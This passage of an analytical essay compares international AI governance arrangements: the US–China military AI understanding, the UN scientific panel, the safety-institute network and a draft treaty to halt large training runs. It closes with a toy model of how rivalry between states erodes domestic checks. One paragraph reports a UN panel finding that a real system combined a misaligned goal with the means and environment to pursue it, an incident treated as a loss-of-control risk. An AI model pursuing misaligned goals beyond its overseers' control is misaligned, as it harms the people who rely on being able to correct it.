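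According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that a human should be involved in any major military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. Checking would first require a definition of "major", and even a commander who approves an AI recommendation in two seconds is arguably "involved".

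The UN has more members but less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which released its first report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the report's warning that policymakers need evidence but may get clear evidence too late to act.

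In September the panel assessed the attack on Hugging Face. Its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for threats that countries must meet together. Chesterman had written in January that there was no evidence of AI causing harm as visceral as Hiroshima, and that is still true.

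At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the idea before anyone has drafted a text. France has a separate set of principles, the Paris Call for AI Security, signed by 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Macron thinks companies should have to accept the principles to enter a market. That would give a coalition some leverage without a UN vote, though countries with small markets would have little.

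The network of AI safety institutes has the technical skill that the UN lacks. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They run joint tests, and an early one showed that small differences in method could change a model's results. China is not a member. Late in 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Like the British institute, it has no power to enter a laboratory. Each institute answers to its own government, so a critic of the network has no single authority to petition.

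The most forceful proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI, a research group, estimates GPT-4 needed. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which would need about two years at full speed to reach that limit. The coalition could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against dangerous projects elsewhere.

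As training became more efficient, the coalition would have to keep lowering its limit, and its inspectors would reach smaller and smaller owners. To slow this, the draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, which means policing what scientists study and publish. Those scientists are part of the society that would otherwise watch the inspectors. The draft covers verification in much more detail than it covers how a citizen could challenge the coalition's decisions.

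| Arrangement | Capacity | Accountability | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Talks and a planned alert channel | To two governments | Absent |
| UN panel and dialogue | Published evidence, no inspections | To all member states, in public | Absent |
| Network of institutes | Skilled testers, access by consent | To each member's government | Not a regulator |
| Draft halt treaty | Chip tracking, inspections, force | To the coalition's governments | Despotic, unless its members add checks |

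### Does rivalry abroad close the corridor at home?

In 1787, Alexander Hamilton warned that countries in constant danger of war would accept standing armies and risk being less free in order to be safer. Deudney's theory builds on the same fear.

Cold War rivalry seems to have both advanced and restricted rights in the United States. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because discrimination helped communist propaganda. But in 1950 the State Department had cancelled the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who criticised American racism when abroad, and in 1956 the FBI began a secret campaign against political groups.

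The formal model can show when rivalry does harm. Suppose a foreign rival adds a constant, r, to what the state gains from building strength, whatever its own society does:

growth of s = max{[h + r − max(0.4 − s, 0)] / 6, 0} − 0.1

At r = 1, the rival gives the state as much reason to build as an equally strong society would. r is an invented parameter, and the other numbers come from the earlier simulation.

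| Start (society, state) | Rival's pressure (r) | End (society, state) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1 | Shackled |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | Shackled |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0, 0.80 | Despotic |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 1 | Despotic |

Moderate rivalry ruins only the weaker country, but strong rivalry ruins both. The despotic state keeps a strength of 0.80 or 1, so under strong rivalry it is as capable as a shackled one.

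The result reverses if rivalry also strengthens society. If society's gain rises by 1 too, even a society far behind the state catches up. Wars that needed mass armies sometimes strengthened society in this way, but an AI race depends mainly on chips, electricity and a few thousand engineers.

Politicians' statements in 2026 mostly suggest a narrower corridor. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Lucy Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026) summarises an international expert report which found that governments increasingly treat AI as a national security matter and that the public has had little say in it.

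If fear of a rival discourages rules at home, a modest agreement could help even without inspectors, because it would lower r. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. His party had just lost the midterm elections, partly over AI, so American voters may have changed his mind more than Xi did. Bessent, meanwhile, said the military understanding would not affect the race and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.
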